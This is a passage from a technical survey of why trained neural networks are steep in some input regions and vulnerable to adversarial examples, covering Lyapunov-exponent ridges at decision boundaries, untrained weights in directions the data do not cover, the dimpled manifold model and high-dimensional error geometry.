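Batch normalization slightly raised accuracy on unattacked inputs and lowered accuracy under attack by 10 to 15 percentage points. The networks with batch normalization had a higher initial learning rate in this comparison, but the 8-layer network still lost 17 points in another comparison at equal rates. Galloway and colleagues consider their results consistent with the theory of exploding gradients.

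The effect of depth fits that theory less well. At 1.21 per layer, going from 13 to 19 layers would make a network about three times as steep, yet accuracy under attack did not fall. The gap between networks with and without batch normalization didn't widen steadily with depth either. Accuracy under attack depends on margins as well as slopes, so larger margins could offset steeper slopes. These experiments are good evidence that batch normalization can make trained networks more vulnerable, but they don't show that exponential growth with depth is the reason.

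## Where a trained network is steep

In a very wide network with random weights, the typical slope is about the same at every input of a given size. Training fits the weights to particular examples, so the slope can become far larger in some parts of the input space than in others. If the steep parts were always those with few examples, a map of slopes would show where the network has too little data to be trusted.

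### Near the training data and away from it

An early large survey seemed to point that way. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets and measured how fast their class probabilities changed with the input. A classifier's scores for the classes are called *logits*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits $f_1, \ldots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

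$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

They measured slope as the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the Jacobian of these probabilities. This describes the average response to a random input change, not the steepest one.

One experiment measured the slope of 20-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST as the input moved around an ellipse through three training images of different digits. Between those images, the ellipse passes through meaningless blends of digits. The slope dropped sharply near each training image and rose in between. It rose less on ellipses through three images of the same digit, and it stayed uniform on random ellipses far from real data.

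Among networks that had fitted all or nearly all of their training labels, those with smaller slopes on test images also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Training with random labels made networks steeper and widened the gap, while adding shifted and flipped copies of the images made them less steep and narrowed it.

Part of the contrast between images and blends comes from the softmax. With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between their logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. Then

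$$\|\nabla_x p\| = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x z\|.$$

Suppose the logit $z$ has a slope of 10 everywhere. The probability $p$ then has a slope of 2.5 where $p = 0.5$, about 0.1 where $p = 0.99$, and 0.001 where $p = 0.9999$. Networks are usually confident about their training images, so their probabilities are nearly flat there, even if their logits are as steep as they are elsewhere. Novak and colleagues found that the slope of the logits predicted test performance less well than the slope of the probabilities.

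The formula gives the same tiny slope for $p = 0.0001$, so a network that is confidently wrong also looks flat. Some misclassified test images had slopes many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the highest slopes were mostly misclassified.

Along the ellipse, a path from a 3 to a 7 leaves the data, but it must also cross a *decision boundary*, where the predicted class changes. Either could explain the rise in slope.

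### Kinks move away from the data

Novak and colleagues also counted how often hidden units switched on or off along a path, a measure that does not involve the softmax. There were fewer switches near training images too.

Such kinks keep moving long after a network has learned its task. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, counted the units whose kinks cut through a small neighborhood of an image. Typically, the count fell early in training, rose, and then fell again well after test accuracy had leveled off. During that second fall, the kinks moved away from the training images and gathered around the decision boundary.

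Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, observed the same migration in vision transformers and small language models. They trace it to a handful of activations that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A signal $z$ lies at a distance of

$$\frac{|w \cdot z + b|}{\|w\|}$$

from the kink of a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$. If $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -1$, the signal $(0.6, 0.5)$ is only 0.07 from the kink, but $(0.6, 100)$ is 70 away. In a small GPT-style model, setting the four largest activations to zero raised the count of nearby kinks from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing four random ones left it at 11.6.

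Fewer kinks make the response straighter near the data but not necessarily flatter, so finding where a network is steep requires measuring its slope.

### Ridges along decision boundaries

For deep networks, a convenient scale is the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*,

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L}\,\log \|J_L(x)\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $J_L$ is the Jacobian of layer $L$'s output with respect to the input. The exponent is the average growth rate per layer of a small input change, in the direction that grows most. A factor of 1.2 per layer gives $\lambda = \log 1.2 \approx 0.18$. An exponent of zero means no net growth, and a negative one means that all small changes shrink. The idea comes from the study of dynamical systems such as fluid flows, where it measures how fast neighboring particles drift apart over a limited time. In a network, the layers play the role of time.

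In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), Storm, Linander and colleagues mapped the exponent at the last hidden layer of trained tanh networks. Their first task used 40,000 points in a plane, split into two classes by a circular boundary. In narrow, deep networks, the exponents formed a ridge of high values along the boundary. In the deepest of these networks, the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the boundary.

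Storm and colleagues then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units on MNIST, and it reached 98.88% accuracy. Projected onto two dimensions, the images formed ten clusters, one per digit. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each cluster and much larger around the edges. The network made more errors on test images with higher exponents. The averaged predictions of ten such networks, trained from different starting weights, were also less certain on those images. When the researchers changed a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose on the way to the boundary and then fell again.

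Some steepness is unavoidable here. If a network outputs −1 at one training point $u$ and 1 at another point $v$, then somewhere on the line between them its slope is at least

$$\frac{2}{\|u - v\|}.$$

A network becomes steep where training pushes its outputs towards −1 and 1 on examples that lie close together. With 10,000 points scattered over a unit square, neighbors are roughly 0.01 apart, so fitting two neighbors on opposite sides of the boundary takes a slope of about 200. If the classes are a full unit apart, a slope of 2 is enough. Getting only the sign right requires no particular slope, because scaling the whole function down doesn't change any decision.

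This also explains why the total stretch on the ridge, $L\lambda$, stopped growing once the networks were deep enough. A stretch of 200 has a natural logarithm of 5.3, which gives an exponent of 0.66 over 8 layers but 0.33 over 16. Exponents from networks of different depths are therefore hard to compare.

Larger networks illustrate the problem. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNets on photographs of food and measured how much small, deliberately chosen input changes grew on their way to the output. The average factor was 781 for a ResNet with 18 layers and 847 for one with 152. Those factors correspond to growth rates of 0.37 and 0.044 per layer, although the two networks are almost equally sensitive. (Kent averages squared changes over coordinates instead of adding them up, so these factors are not singular values.)

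### The effects of training and width

The initial weights have little influence on the final exponents, so whether a network begins in the ordered or the chaotic phase doesn't determine how steep it will be after training. Storm and colleagues initialized networks of 8 hidden layers so that the exponents were mostly negative, close to zero, or mostly positive. By the end of training, all three distributions were centered near zero, which they attribute to the network needing positive exponents on the ridges and negative ones inside the classes.

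Width matters more. As Storm and colleagues added units to each layer, the ridges faded. A very wide hidden layer spreads the inputs over so many dimensions that a linear output layer can separate the classes even if the hidden weights are random. When the researchers trained only the output layer, the error fell as width increased, though training the whole network still worked better. A network can therefore have an accurate decision boundary without a ridge in its hidden layers.

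*Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. The paper proves that a single, infinitely wide hidden layer with random Gaussian weights stretches the space around an input by an amount that depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so the stretching carries no information about the classes. Training finite networks broke this symmetry, and their hidden layers came to magnify areas near decision boundaries, both in two-dimensional tasks and in residual networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, area magnification is not the same as the largest singular value. A layer that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another tenfold leaves areas unchanged, but its exponent is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

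### When the boundary is not the steepest place

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) proves that ridges and decision boundaries are not the same thing, though these experiments could suggest otherwise. Whether a ridge appears depends on the output measured, the training loss and the number of classes.

Their simplest case has two equally common classes. The inputs in each follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the two means are a distance $D$ apart. The best possible boundary is the plane halfway between the means. Let $r$ be the signed distance from that plane. The squares in the two Gaussian exponents cancel, so the logarithm of the odds is linear:

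$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{D}{\sigma^2}.$$

Solving for $p$ and differentiating gives the slope of the probability,

$$\|\nabla_x p\| = \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\Big(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{sech}(t) = 2/(e^t + e^{-t})$. The function $\mathrm{sech}^2$ is 1 at zero and falls off on both sides, so the probability is steepest exactly on the boundary.

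One step earlier, the picture depends on the loss. A network that perfectly minimizes the usual negative-logarithm loss, called *cross-entropy*, has the logit $\alpha r$, whose slope is $\alpha$ everywhere. A network trained with squared error on targets of −1 and 1 instead learns $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$, which has a ridge. For $\sigma = 1$ and means 2 apart, $\alpha = 2$ and the slopes are:

| Distance from the boundary | Probability of the likelier class | Slope of the probability | Slope after squared-error training | Slope of the cross-entropy logit |
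|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 |

All three outputs give the same class at every input, but the boundary appears as a clear ridge in the probability and leaves no trace in the logit. Storm and colleagues used squared error with targets of −1 and 1 in their two-dimensional task, which favors ridges.

The formulas describe a perfectly trained classifier, but a real one can come close to matching them. Panahi and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on 20,000 samples from two Gaussian classes. Its average slope on the boundary was 0.507, compared with 0.5 from the formula.

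With three classes, even the probabilities can be flatter on the boundary than beside it. Panahi and colleagues place the three means at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between the first two classes, the probabilities are $(a, a, 1 - 2a)$, with $a$ between 1/3 and 1/2. Near the center of the triangle, where all three classes are almost equally likely, $a$ is just above 1/3. They prove that the slope has a local minimum across the boundary if

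$$\tfrac13 < a < \frac{\sqrt{57} - 3}{12} \approx 0.379,$$

and a local maximum for larger $a$.

The slope is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which is 0.35 on the boundary when $a = 0.35$. A short way into the first class, the probabilities become about $(0.53, 0.19, 0.28)$ and the eigenvalue rises to 0.38. The first class is then about as likely as the other two combined, so a small step shifts a lot of probability between it and them. Further in, at $(0.69, 0.09, 0.22)$, the eigenvalue is back to 0.35, and it keeps falling after that. The dip in slope at the boundary is shallow, but a small trained network reproduced it.

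The direction of greatest stretching was more reliable than the amount of stretching. In these Gaussian models, that direction is perpendicular to the boundary wherever exactly two classes are tied for first place, even where the slope is at a minimum.

### What the last layer ignores

In the hidden layers, a ridge can even appear where no class changes. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden outputs,

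$$h(x) = \big(\tanh(x_1),\ \tanh(2(x_1 - 1))\big),$$

of which the last layer uses only the first. The class changes at $x_1 = 0$, where the largest singular value of the hidden Jacobian is 1.01. At $x_1 = 1$ it is 2.04, because the second hidden output is steep there. Anyone who mapped the exponents of this network would find the ridge in the wrong place.

This also happens in ordinary training. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network with cross-entropy on two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test problem. At 19% of the test points they examined, the hidden layers were steeper than at the nearest point on the boundary. Further training with a penalty on stretching that doesn't affect the last layer's output reduced that share to 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at about 97%.

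In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) found the reverse, that a large change in the exponents barely affected the classifier. They used the same crescents and networks whose signal changes continuously instead of layer by layer. The ridges followed the boundary closely but did not quite coincide with it, because the exponent is calculated without the final linear layer. When they penalized large exponents over the whole computation, the exponents fell by a similar amount almost everywhere. The final layer compensated for this drop, so the classifications stayed almost identical.

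### Steepness and sparse data

The two-Gaussian model can separate steepness from sparsity because the density of its data is known exactly. With $\sigma = 1$ and means 2 apart, the two classes overlap so much that, along the line through the means, the data are about 7% denser at the boundary than at either mean. With means 6 apart, they are 45 times sparser at the boundary than at the means. The probability is steepest at the boundary in both cases, whether the data there are at their densest or nearly absent.

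More data can even make a boundary steeper. Storm and colleagues report that the ridges were higher when the points were more densely packed, because the nearest examples of opposite classes were then closer together.

There is some evidence for a link with unseen inputs. Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation*, studied how networks respond to classes that were missing from their training data. The hidden layers were steeper on images of these classes than on images of the known ones, and the larger this difference was, the better the networks could tell the two apart. Their explanation is that training draws all images of a class towards a single point in the last hidden layer, which flattens the response within the class. Training also pushes the classes apart, so the path from one to another gets longer. The length of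 that path is the sum of the slopes along it:

$$\text{length} = \int_0^1 \Big\|\frac{d}{dt} h(\gamma(t))\Big\|\,dt,$$

where $h$ is the last hidden layer and $\gamma$ runs from an input in one class to an input in the other. The extra slope must therefore lie mostly in the space between the classes. But the theorem concerns the total slope over everything outside the known classes, and it assumes that pushing classes apart never lowers the slope along any path between them. An individual unseen input can still be in a flat spot.

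ReLU networks grow more certain far from their training data, which also makes their probabilities flat there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, the certainty approaches 100% in almost every direction. In the earlier example of two scores that grow like $2t$ and $t$, the slope of the probabilities at $t = 10$ is only about 0.00005. Pixel values have limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but it shows that a flat response doesn't by itself indicate good coverage.

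A slope map can also fail to show a spike. In the four-point example, the V-shaped minimum-norm fit has a slope of magnitude 100 everywhere except at the kink, so its slope map would look uniform apart from that point. The map for the fit that connects the points with straight lines would show steep slopes only where there are data.

A high slope at an input means that a small change to the input can change the output a lot, and the steepest direction is the change with the largest effect. Across many test images, errors are also more common where the slope is high, although checking the slope does not reveal confident mistakes. One has to compare the predicted classes on both sides of a steep place to tell whether it is a class boundary, and measure the distance to the nearest training examples to tell whether the data there are sparse.

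## Input directions the training data do not cover

A test image can lie close to many training images even if those images hardly vary in thousands of directions around it. The two-input classifier with score $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ was a small example, because its data did not constrain the weight 0.9. In a network trained by gradient descent, such a weight can be left over from the random initialization.

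### Weights that training leaves alone

Take one hidden unit in the first layer, with weight vector $w$. The loss depends on $w$ only through the products $w \cdot x_i$ with the training inputs, so by the chain rule its gradient is a weighted sum of those inputs. Let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to all of them. Then

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \sum_i c_i\, x_i,$$

$$v \cdot \nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \sum_i c_i\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

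$$v \cdot w_{\text{after}} = v \cdot (w_{\text{before}} - \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}) = v \cdot w_{\text{before}}.$$

The argument holds for any values of the numbers $c_i$, which depend on the errors and on the rest of the network. It therefore applies at any depth and for any labels. It also explains why the exact fit of the earlier two-weight linear model depended on its starting weights.

MNIST's corner pixels are always zero, so the weights on them in a fully connected first layer keep their random initial values. If someone later brightens a corner pixel, the change passes through these untrained weights.

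Image data have small but nonzero variance in most directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how the variance of two datasets divides among perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least variable. The first 153 of 784 directions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST, as do the first 216 of 3,072 in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions in CIFAR-10 share the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 1/250 that of the first 216.

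Training adjusts the weights slowly along directions in which the training inputs vary little. In linear regression, each gradient descent step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the weight error along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by $1 - \eta\sigma^2$. With a step size of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0001, 10,000 steps remove only about 10% of the error.

### How steep the network is off the data

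Melamed and colleagues calculate the slope that these leftover weights cause. Their network has $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs without biases, and a single score. The first-layer weights start as Gaussian random numbers with variance $1/d$. The output weights are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and stay fixed. The data lie in a linear subspace that misses $g$ of the $d$ directions, and $g$ is called the dimension gap. At any point $x$ in the subspace where $k$ hidden units are on, the part of the input gradient perpendicular to the subspace satisfies

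$$\|\nabla_{\!\perp} f(x)\| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{g}{2d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-g/16}$.

The perpendicular gradient is the sum of the leftover weights of the $k$ units that are on, each multiplied by $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Every leftover weight vector has $g$ coordinates with variance $1/d$, so the squared length of the sum is about $kg/(md)$. The formula in the theorem uses half of that. Training determines which units are on, but the leftover weights don't influence the outcome, so they remain random.

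For a CIFAR-10-sized input with 2,856 directions missing from the training data and half the units active, the typical slope is 0.68 and the guaranteed slope is 0.48. If only a tenth of the input directions were missing, the typical slope would be 0.22.

A slope of 0.68 is steep for inputs with this many coordinates, because such inputs are long. If each coordinate is around 1 in size, the input has length 55. A step of length about 7 would then reduce a score of 5 to zero, if the slope stayed constant. Random noise of the same length in the missing directions would change the score by only about 0.1, because the slope along any one of them is typically about 0.013. An attacker gets the full slope of 0.68 by combining thousands of small effects with the right signs.

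Since a large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the class flips, Melamed and colleagues also construct a perturbation that does flip it. They add up the leftover weights of all hidden units with negative output weights and subtract those of the units with positive ones. Moving an input in this direction turns the negative units up and the positive ones down. Apart from its sign and length, the perturbation is the same for every input in the subspace. Its length is at most

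$$8\sqrt{2}\;|f(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{g}},$$

where $k'$ counts the units that are on and push against the predicted class.

The theorem's constants are too large to explain the tiny perturbations that fool image classifiers. If a quarter of the units are active and contribute against the prediction, the bound on the perturbation's length in the CIFAR-10-sized example is 47 times the score, so at a score of 1 the perturbation could be nearly as long as the input. The proof also requires the gap to be much larger than the width of the hidden layer, and a gap of 2,856 allows at most 8 hidden units. Melamed and colleagues consider this condition a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem does establish that, for a fixed share of missing directions, the perturbation's length depends on the score and not on the number of input dimensions, while the inputs get longer as dimensions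 are added.

Two changes to training provably reduce the slope perpendicular to the data. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, this slope is at most $\beta\sqrt{2kg/m}$, so smaller initial weights lower the bound in proportion. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the perpendicular part of the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, and the gradient of the loss does not restore it. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, shrinking this part 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps. For a network with 3,072 inputs, this guarantees a perpendicular slope below 0.02.

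An experiment with three-layer networks supports this mechanism. Melamed and colleagues used two datasets, one of points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space and one of MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. When they made the initial first-layer weights smaller, unrestricted attacks and attacks that left the data subspace had to move the input further to succeed. Attacks within the subspace needed almost the same distance as before.

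The theorem covers only flat data. No direction is perpendicular to all of a curved set like the coiled wire, so the three-line argument does not show that training leaves any weight unchanged. Melamed and colleagues pose the case of curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Directions that work like a bias

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that weights left over from initialization are the main cause. With the usual classification losses, the weights keep growing after the network has fitted every label, and in the long run they approach a weighted sum of the training inputs. The leftover part stays the same size, so it becomes negligible. They grant that real training stops long before this limit, which leaves initialization some role.

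In one model, the data form clusters, and the points in each cluster differ from one another in only a few directions. In all the other directions, each cluster has its own random offset, shared by all its points. A network can use these offsets to tell the classes apart, so it learns weights in those directions during training.

An example with a linear classifier shows the effect. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its sign is what decides the true class. There are 100 further inputs, all equal to 0.1 for the first class and −0.1 for the second. The smallest weights that separate the classes are proportional to $(1, 0.1, \ldots, 0.1)$. An example of the first class scores

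$$1 + 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2,$$

and lowering each of the further inputs by 0.2 brings the score to zero. Now spread an offset of the same total length over 10,000 inputs, at ±0.01 each. The score is still 2, but a change of 0.02 per input is enough to cancel it. The Euclidean length of the change is 2 in both cases.

Haldar and colleagues prove a similar pattern for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained until they converge. As the gap between the number of input coordinates and the dimension of the data grows, the change per coordinate that an off-manifold attack requires tends to zero, while the attack's Euclidean length levels off. Their bound on the Euclidean length of attacks along the manifold is about as small or smaller, so the theorem distinguishes the two kinds of attack only when their size is measured by the largest change to a single coordinate.

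One experiment tested this on images by adding gray borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide increased the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 without adding information about the digit. A constant gray pixel works like an additional bias term, except that an attacker can change it. As the borders got wider, perturbations with a smaller Euclidean norm could fool the network, until the effect leveled off.

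They also trained classifiers to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at three resolutions. Increasing the resolution from 64 to 320 pixels per side raised the number of inputs from 12,288 to 307,200, but the estimated dimension of the data rose only from 29 to 31. All the classifiers reached 99% accuracy, but those for higher resolutions lost more accuracy under attacks with the same limit on the change to each input coordinate. Resolution also changes how much of the picture each convolution covers, so the gap between the number of inputs and the dimension of the data may not fully explain the larger losses.

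In simulations with clustered data, smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly. Shrinking the initial weights can't remove weights that the network learns to use during training. These results don't contradict the experiments of Melamed and colleagues, whose data had no offsets outside the subspace.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had earlier proposed a model of how the decision boundary moves during training. They trained a network on red and blue points lying on a horizontal plane in the middle of a three-dimensional space. The boundary settled almost flat against the plane, with shallow dimples that took it just below the red points and just above the blue ones. It did not form the vertical walls between the red and blue areas that one might expect.

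"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes two phases of training. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the low-dimensional surface that contains the training images ("clinging"). In the second, which is usually slower, the boundary bends to the correct side of each group of training points ("dimpling"). The network can keep these dimples shallow if its output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to this surface. A short step in that direction then crosses the boundary and produces an adversarial example. Because the step leads away from all real images of either class, the perturbation looks like noise instead of like the other class.

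The model also offers an explanation for a strange result that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, each labeled with the wrong class it was built to produce, and the network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. Suppose the cats lie at height 0 and the first network's boundary runs beneath them at −1, with "cat" above it. The attack moves the cats down to −2 and labels them "guacamole". A second network first fits its boundary close to the shifted images, then bends it to lie above them, at about −1, so the original cats at height 0 are again on the cat side. Shamir and colleagues don't regard this as refuting the usual explanation, which is that images contain useful patterns that people don't notice.

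For real images, nobody knows the manifold exactly. Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They attacked classifiers with no restriction on direction, along the estimated manifold only, and away from it only. They also compared the length of each unrestricted perturbation with the length of its on-manifold part:

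| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| On-manifold attack length (unrestricted = 1) | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Off-manifold attack length (unrestricted = 1) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Whole perturbation ÷ its on-manifold part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio for a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

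Attacks that had to leave the manifold were almost as effective as unrestricted attacks, while attacks that had to stay on it needed to move the input about four to six times as far. The on-manifold changes also made visual sense. For instance, they turned an 8 into a 2 by darkening parts of the two loops to open them.

The last two rows weaken this evidence. If the scores respond roughly linearly near an image, the on-manifold attack length should equal the ratio in the fifth row, and it nearly does, so the two measurements are not independent. The ratio is also fairly close to that of a random direction, which is mostly off-manifold because most directions are. Only on CIFAR-10 did the perturbations point away from the manifold more than chance would predict. The results fit a network that is about equally sensitive in all directions as well as they fit one that has become especially steep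 off the manifold.

The estimate of the manifold is also rough. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while an unrestricted attack needed to move an image only about 0.3. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why a perturbation made for one network often fools a network with a different design or different training examples.

### Errors on the data manifold

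Missing directions can't fully explain adversarial vulnerability, because attacks that stay on the data manifold also succeed. Shamir and colleagues produced such attacks themselves, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites earlier work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele as a reason the manifold account can't be complete. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold but that others exist on it. They regard the on-manifold examples as ordinary generalization errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that could have appeared in the test set.

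*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear case of data that vary in every input direction. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The points are spread uniformly over both spheres, so no first-layer weight keeps its initial value for lack of data.

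A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million different points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a search along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

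The reason lies in the geometry of spheres. On a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for $n = 500$. Nearly the whole surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever axis one chooses. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

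$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. An error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and even one in ten million gives only 0.23. The bound holds for every classifier, whatever its slope.

A classifier with no errors at all escapes it, and one exists. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares its hidden units instead of applying ReLUs. After a rotation of the inputs, it assigns a point to the outer sphere if

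$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1,$$

which is correct everywhere exactly when every $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. Trained on the same 50 million points, this network got all of them right. With only one million, 325 of the 500 were outside the range, but its estimated error rate was still about $10^{-20}$. At a typical point on the inner sphere, every $z_i^2$ is near 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and the individual mistakes cancel. At a point on the first axis, the sum is just $\alpha_1$, and if $\alpha_1 = 1.2$ the network gets the point wrong.

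These errors do involve sparse data, in the sense that the training data cover some regions thinly. The data vary in every direction but rarely far in any single one, so random training points almost never fall near an axis. The ReLU network's errors also lie in a region so small that none of 20 million random test points fell in it.

This geometry constrains images less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of MNIST images and lay at an average distance of about 6.6 from the images. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The network's test error rate alone therefore does not explain why it is so vulnerable.

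### Inputs confidently assigned to a class

Salvatore and colleagues study which of all possible images a network assigns to each class with a probability above 90%, rather than where the data lie. To sample these images, they start with uniform random noise and change it step by step to raise the class probability until it passes 90%.

They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. If the samples have variance $\lambda_j$ along perpendicular direction $j$, the *participation ratio* is

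$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is exactly 2 for variances of 1, 1 and 0, and about 2.2 for variances of 1, 1 and 0.1. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbors, gave an estimate of at least 500 dimensions for the network and about 20 for natural images.

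On ImageNet, a standard network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. The result was similar for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Inputs that matched "a photo of a bedroom" spread over about as many dimensions as inputs that matched a string of random letters, and both kinds of input looked like noise.

The participation ratio of 3,060 mainly indicates that a tiny change turns almost any noise image into a confident "cat", which is remarkable but close to what calling the network vulnerable already means. The ratio measures the spread of the samples, which began as noise, and a million images of untouched noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. The set of images above a probability threshold has all 3,072 dimensions in any network, robust or not, because it contains a small neighborhood around each of its points (within the allowed pixel range).

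To explain why a high dimension should bring the set close to other images, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model. The class is a filled ellipsoid with $s$ dimensions in a space of $d$ inputs, placed at random. Its squared distance from a random point in the unit cube is on average about

$$\frac{d - s}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{s}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid is flat adds 1/6. In the other directions, only the part of the distance beyond the radius counts. With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

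In the toy model, increasing the dimension while holding the radii fixed shrinks the distance. But the radii matter as much. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with $R = 1$ has a squared distance of about 468, hardly less than that of a single point. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, far more than the 0.5 usually allowed in attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The model makes it plausible that high-dimensional classes lie near every image, but not as near as real adversarial examples.

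The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, and noise images had to be moved further to reach those classes. Salvatore and colleagues found nearly the same distances when they started from natural images, which they tested for one class. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

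None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional classes, so training on adversarial examples could have changed both quantities without one causing the other. The sampling method also creates part of the link between dimension and distance, because samples that hardly move from their starting noise keep its high dimension. A low dimension is not necessary for moderate robustness either, since one network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000. Showing that dimension is the cause would require lowering it directly and testing whether robustness increases.

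### How much the missing directions explain

The best estimate for real images still comes from the restricted attacks of Shamir and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, an unrestricted attack needed an average perturbation length of 0.30, within the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5, while an attack along the estimated manifold needed 1.87. If the manifold estimate is right, poorly covered directions account for most of the vulnerability at the usual limit, although errors would remain without them.

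MNIST illustrates how a network can have such errors and still do well on tests. The hypothetical error set of Gilmer and colleagues was far from most images because its boundary cut across the direction in which the images vary most. They also constructed a second set, with its boundary across a direction of little variation. It contained only 0.01% of the images, but its average distance from an image was 0.084. A network with errors in this second set would do well on almost any ordinary test, but a tiny perturbation would make it fail.

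However, the factor of six on CIFAR-10 depends on the autoencoder's 128 dimensions. For a network equally sensitive in all directions, a manifold with 20 dimensions would give a factor of 12, and one with 1,000 would give a factor of less than 2. It is also unclear how much of the sensitivity in these directions is left over from initialization and how much the network has learned from small differences between the classes. Smaller initial weights and weight decay should remove the leftover part, but they would reduce the learned part much less because it helps the network fit its labels.

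## When a steep response becomes an adversarial example

To change a network's decision, an attacker only has to push the predicted class's score below another class's. How far the input has to move depends on the gap between the two scores, called the margin, and on how fast that gap can shrink as the input moves.
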